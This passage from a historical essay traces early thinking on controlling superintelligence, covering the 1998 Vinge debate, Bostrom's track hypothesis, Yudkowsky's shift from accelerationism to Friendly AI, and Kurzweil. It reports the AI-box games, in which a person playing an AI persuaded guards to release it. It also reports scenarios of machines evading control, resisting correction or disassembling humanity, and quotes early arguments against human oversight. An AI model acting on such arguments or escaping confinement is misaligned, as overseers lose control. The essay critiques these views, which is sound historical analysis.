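| Peter McCluskey | The word "singularity" | Nothing | Leaves it out |
| Max More | Speed | Superintelligences will need to work with people and companies | Leaves it out |
| Michael Nielsen | Whether the future is predictable | AI may have no wish to dominate people | Argues that it may not need to be met |
| Mitchell Porter | How to sort scenarios | Nothing | Leaves it out |
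| Anders Sandberg | How technology spreads | Considers whether the first owner could dominate everyone else | Assumes it will be met, without saying so |
| Damien Sullivan | Understanding | Faster minds might "swamp us all" | Leaves it out |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Why the Singularity is coming and is good | Imposing goals on an AI is dangerous | Argues that it need not be met |

Six of the thirteen left the condition out, and by a rough count only a tenth of the text concerned what the machines would want or who would control them. This is partly because Hanson had asked about Vinge's concept, not about safety. None of the commenters argued that people could not keep control, although Vinge had held that view in 1993.

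Benford and More did describe a possible substitute for control. If a superintelligence needs people's cooperation, people can withhold it, whether or not the machine is docile. But the machine might pay or persuade them to cooperate, much as Good had imagined a machine getting around the people in charge of its power switch. More also allowed that the limits would be weaker if advanced robots and nanotechnology came first. Vinge disagreed with Benford and thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure.

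Nielsen argued that intelligence does not imply ambition. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that people and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species because they mostly want different things. This is a fair reply to the claim that a superintelligence must want to rule. But people have wiped out many species without wanting to rule them, by using the land those species needed. Nielsen's hope therefore depends on the machines not needing what people need. Vinge agreed that the best machines might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, but warned that "second and third rate superhumans" could stay behind.

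Sandberg asked whether superintelligent AI might give its first owner practically unlimited power. He thought it would not, because rivals would be working on the same thing and everyone would have warning from early prototypes. The danger he considered was a person who owns an obedient machine, so he assumed the docility that Good had made a condition.

Chislenko came closest to proposing research. He wanted work on systems of many agents, on game theory and on contracts, so that the future would not belong to one "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". Such work would help machines cooperate with one another, but whether they would also look after people depends on whether people have anything to bargain with.

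### Bostrom and the park benches

Bostrom explained most clearly why it matters whether the future is predictable. He separated three ideas that people called the Singularity, which he named Verticality (extremely fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He doubted Unpredictability and regretted that some people had made it part of the definition. He argued that if nothing could be known about the world after the Singularity, trying to steer towards a good outcome would be pointless, because nobody could tell which present actions would help.

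This is a strong objection to the idea that the future is unknowable, at least as a guide to action. It does not prove that the future is knowable, but it shows that trying to steer makes sense only for people who believe that some of the consequences can be foreseen.

Bostrom thought that people could foresee quite a lot, because they would create the superintelligences or might even become them. They should therefore be able to influence the machines' values, and the machines would have the power to make the world fit those values. He called this the "track hypothesis". Once a value has set the track, events move towards the state of the world that contains the most of that value. To predict the future, people would mainly need to know what the most influential people will value when the first superintelligence is built.

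The argument has three steps:

1. People will choose the values of the first superintelligence.
2. Unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they chose.
3. It will not change its most fundamental values later.

Bostrom defended the third step by rejecting the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and adopt some worthier goal. He wrote that this is at most a law of human psychology, which a machine need not share. A superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine.

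He did not explain why a machine would keep its values, but a natural reason is that changing them would be a mistake by its present values. A machine that wants park benches, for example, can predict that there will be fewer of them if it stops wanting them. Good did not say in his 1958 lecture whether machines that design other machines would pass on the aim of serving people. The same reasoning suggests that they would try to, because a machine with that aim would want its successors to have it too, although it might fail to build them correctly.

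The problem is in the second step. If a "serious mistake" is anything that gives the machine the wrong values, the claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how likely a good outcome is. If it means something rare or obvious, Bostrom needed evidence, and he gave none. Minsky had written in 1984 that the slightest careless accident might be enough.

This problem is worse because, as Bostrom's park bench example shows, intelligence does not correct bad values. A machine with the wrong values would pursue them with great skill and never see the error. Bostrom used the example only to show that such a mind is possible, and set it aside because nobody would choose to build one. But a designer who wanted something sensible could still build one by mistake, by specifying its values badly.

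The argument also leaves open whose values would win. A superintelligence that served a dictator would satisfy all three steps. Bostrom did not claim that the result must be good, and in *What is Transhumanism?*, from about the same time, he wrote that the possible futures range from "unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life". In the debate, though, he treated failure as an exception and did not call for work on avoiding it.

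### Yudkowsky's good and inevitable Singularity

Yudkowsky, then a teenager, went much further. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was "with Them". He later changed his mind, but in 1998 he was the debate's most committed accelerationist. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", and he called 2005 a target date.

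He argued that the Singularity was inevitable because every intelligent species either reaches it or dies out. Nuclear war, runaway nanotechnology or "imposing arbitrary coercions on AIs" might kill a species first, but he thought that humans had no stable third option. He was generalizing about every intelligent species, though nobody has observed any civilization but ours. It is plausible that a technological society cannot stay as it is for long, but it might still be able to delay a particular machine by fifty years.

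His case that the Singularity was good runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows what is ultimately good.
2. Superintelligent beings would be better than people at working it out.
3. They would also be more likely to act on it.
4. So the best thing people can do is to create them.

He openly concluded that if the Singularity turned out to be evil, the new beings would realise this and stop. He also held that if they exterminated people, their reasons would be so compelling that the victims, once upgraded, would agree.

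Yudkowsky pointed out that this assumes moral questions have true answers. If morality is arbitrary, he wrote, he could be "suicidally wrong". But the third step can fail even if moral truths exist, because a machine such as Bostrom's park-bench builder could know what is good and not care about it. Yudkowsky's argument implied that nobody needed to choose a superintelligence's initial values, but it fails if Bostrom was right that a superintelligence would keep them.

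The argument also fits badly with the Extropian Principles. More had criticised faith that some superior force would solve our problems, because such faith makes people passive. Yudkowsky was not passive about building the machine, but he left it entirely to the machine to decide what it should do.

He also had a technical objection to control. If programmers give an AI the goal "serve humans", the meaning of the words can drift as the machine changes, until "humans" means robots or "serve" means exterminate. He concluded that people should never lie to an AI or try to control it "except with truthful logic". He was objecting to the kind of remedy Good had proposed in 1958, and the problem he described is real.

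Yudkowsky instead proposed an AI that holds only goals it can support by reasoning. If its reasoning went wrong, he claimed, the goals would collapse and the machine would become inert. That would be an attractive safety feature, but he gave no reason to expect it. Faulty reasoning often leads people to a confident false conclusion, and it could do the same to a machine. The designers would also have to give the AI some starting point for reasoning about goals. Still, Yudkowsky, who rejected control more firmly than the other commenters, also thought hardest about how a machine's goals might fail.

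### Vinge's replies

Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and took this as a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was a Good Thing and nearly inevitable. Vinge observed that this "classic combo" had driven many of the most successful ideologies, "independent of the truth of the underlying claims". He added that the combination is sometimes true, so people should watch events and take part as constructively as they can.

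The warning applies to more than Yudkowsky. Someone who believes that something is both good and inevitable may see nothing left to do except help it along. If they thought it good but avoidable, they would have to work for it, and if they thought it inevitable but dangerous, they would have to prepare. Moravec's argument in *Mind Children* also treats its predicted future as both good and inevitable. Vinge had called the Singularity inevitable in 1993 but had not promised that it would be good.

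In 1998, Vinge told Brin that his version of the Singularity did not rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In reply to More, he said that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He told Hanson that if the change were slow, thinking in advance about what superhuman minds might be like would be a matter of life and death. That view is in tension with his claim that such minds are unknowable, which he still found intuitively right but had begun to doubt.

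He did not expect the slow version. In a mid-September post to the mailing list, he called betting on the possibilities foolish but ranked them anyway, with a "very hard takeoff" first. He put no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage such complex software.

In both 1998 and his 2003 notes, Vinge's worst case was a fast transition during an arms race. He imagined two countries with military programmes, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and as the race comes down to its final hours, both take very big risks. Vinge thought this "might be a real extinction event". The scenario is a stronger argument for agreements between countries than anything in the 1993 essay, where he dismissed bans as useless.

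Vinge also guessed that people would have to build the largest systems with methods closer to biology than to ordinary engineering, and that the results would be as unpredictable as animals. He thought people would accept this even where lives were at stake, as they had long relied on dogs. But people have bred and trained dogs for thousands of years, and a dog that turns out badly can do only limited harm.

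Vinge closed with an essay he wrote in 1996, which is gentler than his 1993 essay. He acknowledged that people fear the post-human era because they think of how humans treat animals. He suggested bacteria and business corporations as better models. Bacteria share genes, and a failed company's knowledge can survive in other companies, so the losers of a competition still contribute something. A network of superhuman minds might work the same way and "need not be a cruel world". This is comforting for minds that belong to the network, but Vinge did not explain why the network would be as kind to people outside it.

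### An argument on the mailing list

The open discussion did not go as Hanson had hoped, and on 16 September he conceded that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough for a focused debate. He now took Vinge to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity reveals itself to each person "after the profession of he who saw it". In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) had also tried to list what a rational debate would be about. He named six factors, including progress in computing, the way a self-improving AI would develop, and the response of society. Control was not among them. The omission is less significant because the list was about whether a Singularity would happen, but he added that he did not "ultimately care" about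 what controlled life afterwards.

Hanson later published a selection of fifteen posts from the discussion. It does not include the exchange that dealt most directly with control.

That exchange began on 7 September with *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, in which Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had once been sure that superhuman minds would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this "precludes taking us apart for spare atoms", which he thought simple efficiency might require. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater", which is the bleakest form of the successor view. He wrote that his commitment to the Singularity hardly depended on how likely that outcome was.

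A list member who signed himself den Otter replied the same day in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (den Otter, 1998). He thought superintelligence should come from people gradually enhancing and uploading themselves, "*not* from AIs". He wanted transhumanists to raise money and set up a research facility for this purpose.

Yudkowsky answered that this would be far too slow, since enhancing the brain would take at least a decade and the world might not last that long. He also trusted humans even less than AIs. He thought trying to control the Singularity would only make things worse, because the forces inside it depended far more on the outside world than on how it started. This contradicts Vinge, whose only hope of influence in 1993 was setting the initial conditions.

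den Otter then put the choice in a more useful form. People should compare the chance of a worldwide disaster during the extra years with the chance that an AI would kill them. To take invented numbers, suppose that waiting adds a 5% risk of a ruinous war but cuts the risk from superintelligence from 30% to 10%. Then waiting is clearly better. If it adds 40% and makes the machine no safer, it is clearly worse. The main question, he wrote, should be "what's safer" and not "what's easier".

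The obvious weakness of his plan was that it would mostly protect the people who carried it out. He expected the best-adapted to become superintelligent and called the fate of everyone else "very uncertain". He wanted members of his group to watch each other closely and upgrade at the same moment, after which "all bets are off". He cared about control more than almost anyone else in the debate, but he mainly wanted control over his own future.

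Yudkowsky and den Otter were still arguing in March 1999. Yudkowsky now gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. In a message quoted by den Otter (1999) in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and a self-improving AI in about 2020. On those dates, the AI, which was his preferred route, would come after the war unless somebody hurried. In another message in the same thread, den Otter quoted him as saying that people could not "afford to be choosy" about which kind of superintelligence came first. Den Otter replied, "We _must_ be choosy", and wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could become superintelligent himself.

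## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the founding of the Singularity Institute

In March 1999 Yudkowsky was still telling den Otter that people were in no position to be choosy about which superintelligence came first. In June 2001 he published a book-length design for a superintelligence that would be good to people, and by 2008 he thought that his early plans could have killed everyone. He wrote so much during these years that most of the steps in this change can be dated.

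### Hastening the Singularity, 1996 to 1998

Yudkowsky recalled in 1998 that his interest began with a library copy of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*. On page 47 he read that creating greater intelligences would take the world "beyond our understanding", and he thought at once that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

A few months later, aged 17, he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced it to the Extropians on 18 November 1996 in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. The essay offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. It was interim because Yudkowsky did not claim to know the real one and hoped that a greater mind would find it. He also said that the essay explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and a reader who agreed would have had little reason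 to ask what goals the machines would have.

In *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky turned to how such a machine might work. He posted a half-finished version on 7 September 1998, during the debate on Vinge, with a notice headed *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*. The paper was about "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. In a section titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", he told designers never to let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the AI.

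The Australian writer Damien Broderick told Yudkowsky to calm down, because nobody had ever taken Asimov's laws seriously, least of all Asimov. Yudkowsky replied by quoting Asimov, who had reported that people working in AI sometimes told him the laws would be a good guide. Yudkowsky feared that venture capitalists and managers would also insist on built-in rules, which he called "coercions". He thought fiction about mad robots wrongly taught readers that robots needed more restraints, when the restraints were what would drive them mad.

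Another list member, Michael Lorrey, suggested giving the AI a single rule, to pursue its rational long-term self-interest, which would lead it to avoid harming others. Yudkowsky rejected that too, as another human prejudice. He did not want the AI to start with any fixed rule, whether to serve people, to look after itself or "even to serve the truth". This directly opposed Good's condition, since Yudkowsky was treating docility as a defect.

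### Why he expected the machine to do right

In his comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky had claimed that superintelligent beings would be likelier than people to act on what is good. He gave his reasons in longer texts, above all *Singularity Analysis* (1998). Put together, the argument runs:

1. Either something is truly worth doing or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, no choice is better than any other, so people can ignore that possibility when they decide what to do.
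3. If something is, a superintelligence will be better than people at finding out what.
4. A mind that keeps redesigning itself will lose any goal that has no reason behind it, and keep the goals it can justify.
5. So it will end up doing what is truly worth doing.
6. Goals that programmers impose can only get in the way, or make the machine unstable.
7. So people should build the machine soon and impose nothing on it.

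The reasoning about a meaningless world has a simple mathematical form, which Yudkowsky set out in a message to Bostrom in February 1999. Let *p* be the probability that something has value. The expected difference in value between two actions is then

*p* × (the difference if something has value) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is always zero, so whichever action is better if something has value is better overall, whether *p* is 99% or 1%. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI with no goals could act as if some unknown goal were worthwhile, and start by thinking about what it might be. He called this a formal result.

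The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to a machine that chooses actions by estimating what has value, and Yudkowsky assumed that every intelligent mind must reason that way. Bostrom's park-bench builder chooses whichever action leads to more benches. The probability that something else is truly worthwhile doesn't affect its choice, so the argument gives it no reason to stop.

Yudkowsky's argument that unjustified goals would disappear was closer to engineering. Each time the machine rewrote itself, a goal might get lost or garbled. The machine could work the goal out again only if it followed from its stored knowledge, so a goal that a programmer had simply typed in would be gone for good. Yudkowsky held that "questions of morality are questions of truth", so he expected moral goals to survive. He estimated an 85% chance that every seed AI people could design had a point past which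 justified goals were certain to replace unjustified ones.

That underestimates how hard a machine might work to keep its goals. A bench-building machine could store its goal safely and check that each new version of itself still has it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that clever people often replace the goals evolution gave them with their own. This suggests that goals can change as intelligence grows, but it hardly shows that they change towards the truth.

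Even if the whole argument worked, it would not protect people. Yudkowsky wrote that when he once said superintelligences would be ethical, he did not have "the faintest idea" what the word meant, and that the ultimate good might involve breaking humanity up for its atoms. He reduced the matter to whether the machines would need atoms, whether they would value humans and, if they did, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, everyone would die. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and did not know the answer to any of them. "I don't need one", he added, because he would do whatever turned out to be right.

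### First precautions, 1999

Bostrom reacted to Yudkowsky's formal result with "What?!?" and then offered a compromise in which designers could give the AI respect for human rights as a fundamental value. If there was an objective morality, the AI would discover it and change its values accordingly. Once it was intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes, people could give it full control over its own motives.

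Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that, though happier if the AI worked out the same goals from what it knew. He worried that a built-in goal would conflict with the AI's own reasoned version of it, even over something as small as priorities. He preferred to explain to the machine why a goal was good and what would happen if it failed.

Yudkowsky also agreed that the AI should be cautious about changing itself. If it damaged its own programming, it would at worst shut down, but if it damaged its goals, the result could be "unbounded catastrophe". He thought this caution would be necessary only until the machine became superintelligent, after which "fallibility is no longer an issue". The precaution would therefore end just as a mistake became most dangerous.

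In March Yudkowsky went further, writing in the thread *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that he had "decoupled" his goal system from the concept of objective morality, so that the design no longer depended on there being one. In another message, he called an AI "considerably more trustworthy than a human" but still fallible, and listed precautions that designers should explain to it, including that a human should review any change to its goals. That is a form of control, even if he would not have called it that. In July he was still telling the list that Asimov's laws were "a really, really bad idea".

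### The plan of January 2000

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published two long documents. *The Plan to Singularity* described how to build a seed AI and proposed a "Singularity Institute" to do it. *The Singularitarian Principles* set out what the movement's supporters believed.

Yudkowsky's plan was to build AI before a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected and thought might kill everyone. He estimated that, if nobody intervened, AI would arrive in 2020, while nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010 or earlier. Somebody therefore had to bring AI forward by at least ten years, and he set 2010 as the target and 2005 as the preferred date. His arrival estimates were guesses, partly interpolated from experts' guesses, and the case for haste depended on nanotechnology otherwise arriving before AI.

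The work would begin with a new programming language called Flare and an AI that helped programmers. Companies would adopt these tools, and an industry would grow around them. Volunteers would improve the code, and in the end a central team would build the seed AI. Yudkowsky thought about $100,000 would be enough to start and $300,000 enough to keep going for three years.

In the last stage he described, the team would quietly rent a supercomputer and run the program, which would quickly pass human intelligence and take over the project. It would use a small laboratory in the institute's basement to develop nanotechnology within days, disable the world's nuclear weapons and end death. Nobody in this account checks the machine's goals before it takes charge. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would reach "the level where it can decide what to do next".

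Yudkowsky did plan for the possibility that the board of directors would mismanage the seed AI project. He wanted the institute to publish its accounts and share its information so that, if this happened, staff could leave and start a new institute.

An appendix shows how Yudkowsky could think carefully about risk and still leave this out. It gives a formal rule for choosing between two actions: multiply the probability of each future by its value and add up the results. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never done this arithmetic and relied on rough comparisons and rules of thumb drawn from it. In his example, one action leads to a nanotechnology war with 30% probability and to the Singularity with 50%. The other leads to war with 20% and to the Singularity with 45%. If other futures count as zero, the second action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.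 The example treats the Singularity as a single outcome with a single value. Splitting it into one that goes well and one that kills everyone might have reversed the advice, because speed could make the bad version more likely.

His definition of failure had the same gap, because it did not cover a superintelligence that killed every human and survived. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the Singularity for good.

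### Against bans

In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky argued that waiting would not help either, because somebody would eventually create a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could choose only which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because "at least intelligence can have conscience". Delay would also mean that people then alive would die of old age. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay alive. As in 1998, he would accept human extinction if it created something better, a possibility he now called the "Shiva-Singularity".

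Yudkowsky opposed bans on principle. He even opposed restricting nanotechnology, which he expected to lead inevitably to a worldwide war. He argued that if democracies gave it up, rogue states or terrorists would develop it, that supporters of different technologies would start sabotaging each other, and that a legislator who agreed to regulate nanotechnology would soon move on to AI. In the plan, he suggested that the project be ready to move to Australia or China, or go underground, if the law became too restrictive.

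Yudkowsky supported stopping the spread of a dangerous technology, as with nuclear weapons, but called it suicide to suppress its development. This distinction is useful for weapons, because the first country to have one can choose not to use it, but less useful for a machine that might endanger its makers the first time they run it.

### Founding the institute

The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence, opened in February 2000. On 18 May Yudkowsky released version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, hurrying to have it ready for a gathering held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology. In the announcement, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, he wrote that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived". At the gathering he discussed starting an organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel,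 and on 27 July the three of them founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky had written in January that he was "extremely reluctant" to be a founder, because he wanted to spend his time on the AI.

The institute soon dropped much of Yudkowsky's plan. In a note he added later, he explained that a private team would build the seed AI, without open-source volunteers and perhaps without an industry. He now thought the job might take fewer resources than he had expected.

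On 8 April 2001 he told the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute had become a public charity. A longer version appeared on the Foresight Institute's website as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In it he wrote that the institute was studying "Friendly AI", which he described as "goal architectures for benevolence", and was starting to promote it to other AI projects. Promoting it would have made little sense in 1998, on the view that any sufficiently intelligent machine would find out what is right and do it, because other projects would then have needed no advice about benevolence.

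### What *Creating Friendly AI* proposed

*Creating Friendly AI* came out on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky set out to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent and keep it benevolent while it improved itself. He capitalized "Friendly" to mark it as a technical term.

A docile machine accepts control, and an obedient one follows orders. Both depend on the person in charge, who may be foolish or wicked, and on that person staying in charge. A Friendly AI would want what is good for people, so it would refuse harmful orders and keep treating people well after it became too powerful for anyone to command. In 1958, Good had proposed a similar aim of serving human beings, but Yudkowsky tried to explain how a machine could have such an aim and keep it.

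Friendliness would be the machine's only ultimate goal. It would pursue everything else, including its own survival and improvement, only as a means to that goal. Like Bostrom's bench builder, it would then have a reason to pass the goal on when it rewrote itself.

But a machine with a slightly wrong goal would also protect the error. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that the AI should treat its current description of its goal as an estimate, and what the programmers said about the goal as evidence. He called this "external reference semantics". Suppose programmers want a machine to relieve suffering, but describe the goal as reducing the number of people who report pain. A machine that took the description as final might stop people from reporting. One that took it as a clue to what the programmers meant would recognize that silencing people was a misreading, and would accept correction.

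Yudkowsky extended the idea to the programmers. Under "causal validity semantics", the AI would understand that its goals came from fallible people and would want to correct mistakes they had made without noticing. In 1998 he had relied on the machine to find the truth about morality from a blank start, but now it would start with what people had given it and improve on that.

This improves on Good's condition, because people would do the work before the machine existed. The difficulty then becomes getting the machine to care about what the programmers meant and to recognise good evidence of it. A machine that cared instead about hearing them say "well done" would look much the same at first, but might later find that threats or drugs produced the words more reliably.

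The design also leaves open what is good for people who disagree. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky favoured a version of Friendly AI based on "volition", in which the machine would respect the choices of all humans and indeed of all minds. In 2004 he proposed a more ambitious approach, coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine would try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. By then he regarded preserving a goal through self-modification and deciding what the goal should be as separate problems.

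### Confinement as a game

Vinge had argued in 1993 that a superhuman AI could talk its way out of confinement. If he was right, people could not rely on locking up an unfriendly AI as an alternative to the hard problem of designing a Friendly one. Yudkowsky tested Vinge's argument on volunteers. He played the AI, and the volunteer played a guard, sure that no argument would persuade him to release it. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours.

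The *Timeline of AI safety* lists AI-box games in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005, and the guard let the AI out in all three. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had played two more and lost both. He never published the transcripts, so nobody can tell whether his methods would work on a trained guard or on several people at once. Five games are not much evidence, but even a human playing the AI persuaded three confident guards to let him out.

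### The premise he gave up

In the autumn of 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about where his younger self had gone wrong. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he identified the flaw as his unexamined assumption that what is right must be compelling to any sufficiently intelligent mind. In the list above, this assumption connects finding out what is worth doing with doing it.

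Yudkowsky had come to think that no argument could compel every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and if an argument, even a sound one, moves one such system to act, somebody could in principle build another that processes the same argument and does something else. So a machine might understand human morality perfectly and have no motivation to act on it. Bostrom had said much the same in the 1998 debate, when he denied that a superintelligence would revolt against its goals in favour of worthier ones.

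By his own account, Yudkowsky gave up the premise through his own work, not because someone argued him out of it. He recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that in 2000 he began working on how to give an AI a morality, as a contingency plan in case life had no objective meaning. Through this he saw how much could go wrong. For some time he described each change as an improvement to his old strategy and avoided saying that the strategy had been mistaken.

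The texts of the time support this. The surviving copy of *The Singularitarian Principles* is a revision of 19 April 2001, and one passage must be later than the original, because Yudkowsky refers in it to "the invention of Friendly AI". In that passage, he wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and added in brackets "probably true". He doubted only that super-ethical behaviour would look like kindness or love to humans. In the revised text, he still called for reaching the Singularity as fast as possible. So two months before he published *Creating Friendly AI*, he still thought that a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical, which would make designing a Friendly AI unnecessary. By his later account, he gave up this belief completely only a year or two afterwards.

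Yudkowsky remembered starting this work about a year later than his messages indicate. In February and March 1999, he was already separating his design from objective morality and asking for human review of changes to an AI's goals. He may have forgotten these messages, or not counted them because he still opposed giving the AI an initial goal.

When Yudkowsky helped to found the institute, he used "Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. He later wrote on his website that the word had a much narrower meaning then. That is true of his own usage, but he already knew the broader meaning, because in *The Singularitarian Principles* he had allowed supporters to use the word for any drastic change caused by accelerating technology.

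In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky returned to the idea of a superintelligence that takes people apart. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". Ten years earlier he had thought such a machine might be right to do this, but he now expected it to have no good reason.

### From building an AI to reducing the risk

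The institute changed its stated aim more slowly than Yudkowsky changed his mind. American charities give their main purpose each year on a tax return called Form 990, which makes it possible to compare the wording:

- For 2000 to 2006, the *Timeline of AI safety* gives the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".
- In April 2001, the announcement on the Foresight Institute's website described the long-term purpose as to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first seed AI.
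- In 2007 the purpose on the tax return changed. It was still to develop an AI, but one that was safe and stable, and also to build a research community.
- In June 2010 the charity evaluator GiveWell described the mission as lowering the risks of creating AI far beyond human abilities, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). The writer had spoken to the institute's president, Michael Vassar.
- In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2010, MIRI put the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.
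- In its strategic plan of 2011, the Singularity Institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI.

The Institute's main aim therefore changed from building an AI to reducing the risk between 2007 and June 2010. The 2007 tax return is the first sign of the change, but a charity can leave old wording on a form for years, and the new purpose still included building an AI. No statement on the list before 2010 gives reducing risk as the main aim.

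Safety was part of the aim much earlier, though the word "Friendly" does not prove that it was part of the aim at the founding. The institute would have filed its return for 2000 after that year ended, and Yudkowsky may already have been writing *Creating Friendly AI* by then. In January 2000, he described the project's purpose in terms of speed and left the machine's values to the machine. The earliest dated evidence that the institute was working on those values is the April 2001 announcement.

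The two aims are also closer than they look. Anyone who believes that somebody will soon build a superintelligence, and that most designs would be fatal, may conclude that the safest course is to build a good one first. Yudkowsky held this view for years, and it let him keep the goal from 2000 while giving up the reasoning behind it. The view makes sense unless one doubts that anybody, including the institute, can build a good one in time.

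In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They call for an international agreement to stop its development, the kind of ban that Yudkowsky had described in 2000 as suicide.

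## Ray Kurzweil's books and Bill Joy's objection

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the best-known optimistic book on superintelligence, Kurzweil discussed Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI in a few sentences. He called such proposals useful for discussion but did not think anyone could guarantee that a superintelligence would have human values. He still expected things to go well, mainly because he thought people would merge with their machines.

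### How Kurzweil's Singularity differs from Good's

Good's intelligence explosion starts when a machine designs a better machine, whereas Kurzweil's Singularity is the late stage of a trend that he traces through the whole history of technology. He defines the Singularity as a "period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it irreversibly transforms human life.

In *Promise + Peril* (2000), Kurzweil described a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. He wrote that the rate of major innovation was doubling about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the starting rate. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. But progress has no agreed unit, and the forecast depends heavily on the trend lasting the whole century, because about half of the total falls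 in the 2090s.

Self-improving machines are still part of the trend Kurzweil describes, but no single machine starts it. In 2005 he thought it inevitable that AI would reach human levels and then "soar past" them, partly because machines can share knowledge and run on ever better hardware.

The difference that matters most for control is who becomes superintelligent. Kurzweil's argument runs roughly as follows:

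1. People will put computers into their bodies and brains.
2. The nonbiological part of their thinking will keep growing, while the biological part stays as it is.
3. Most human thinking will therefore become nonbiological.
4. So the superintelligence will consist of people, and it will reflect human values "because it will be us".

If people and machines become one, no separate machine is left to be docile, and Good's condition seems not to arise.

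### *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, 1990

Muehlhauser wrote in his timeline that this book did not mention AI risk. *Our Concept of Ourselves*, the section where a reader would most expect to find it, does not mention it. In that section, Kurzweil asked how people would feel once machines could do the things they took most pride in. He expected a computer to beat every human chess player within one or two decades, and thought that computers would probably understand a book or newspaper between 2000 and 2050.

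Kurzweil worried about human self-esteem. People had once thought themselves special because they believed the sun and stars revolved around them, and later because of their intelligence, and they would soon need another reason. He did not ask what the machines might want. He wrote that "we have computers to serve us". He expected at least a century to pass after the first electronic computers before anyone could seriously argue that machines were people's equals, and concluded, "We should have time to adjust".

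Kurzweil later said that in the mid-1980s he was deeply concerned that people with ordinary laboratory equipment could engineer new diseases, but he left this danger out of the book because he did not want to give anyone ideas. He accepted that it was reasonable for critics to then accuse him of ignoring the pitfalls of technology.

Kurzweil's explanation for the omission is unusually frank for an optimist, but it covers only pathogens. Nobody in 1990 could have used the idea of a disobedient superintelligence to hurt anyone, so he must have had another reason for leaving out the risk from AI. Most likely, he did not yet see AI as a danger.

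### *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999

Kurzweil said that he tried to account for both promise and peril in his next book on the subject, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but its structure hardly shows this. The book devotes four chapters to the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 and none to danger. The summary of the 2009 chapter mentions a growing "neo-Luddite movement" against technology.

According to Muehlhauser, Kurzweil discussed AI risk only briefly, in an imagined conversation with a reader. The reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for the chance to expand our minds, and Kurzweil answers, "Yeah, basically."

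Muehlhauser was right that the treatment is brief, but he overlooked another passage. Kurzweil also reprinted several paragraphs on control over intelligent machines, and disclosed only on the following page that their author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted the passage at length. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered two cases:

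- People let the machines make all the decisions. They do so gradually, because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that nobody else can run it. Switching the machines off would then "amount to suicide".
- People keep control. But the people in question are a tiny elite, who no longer need anyone else's work and can do as they like with the rest.

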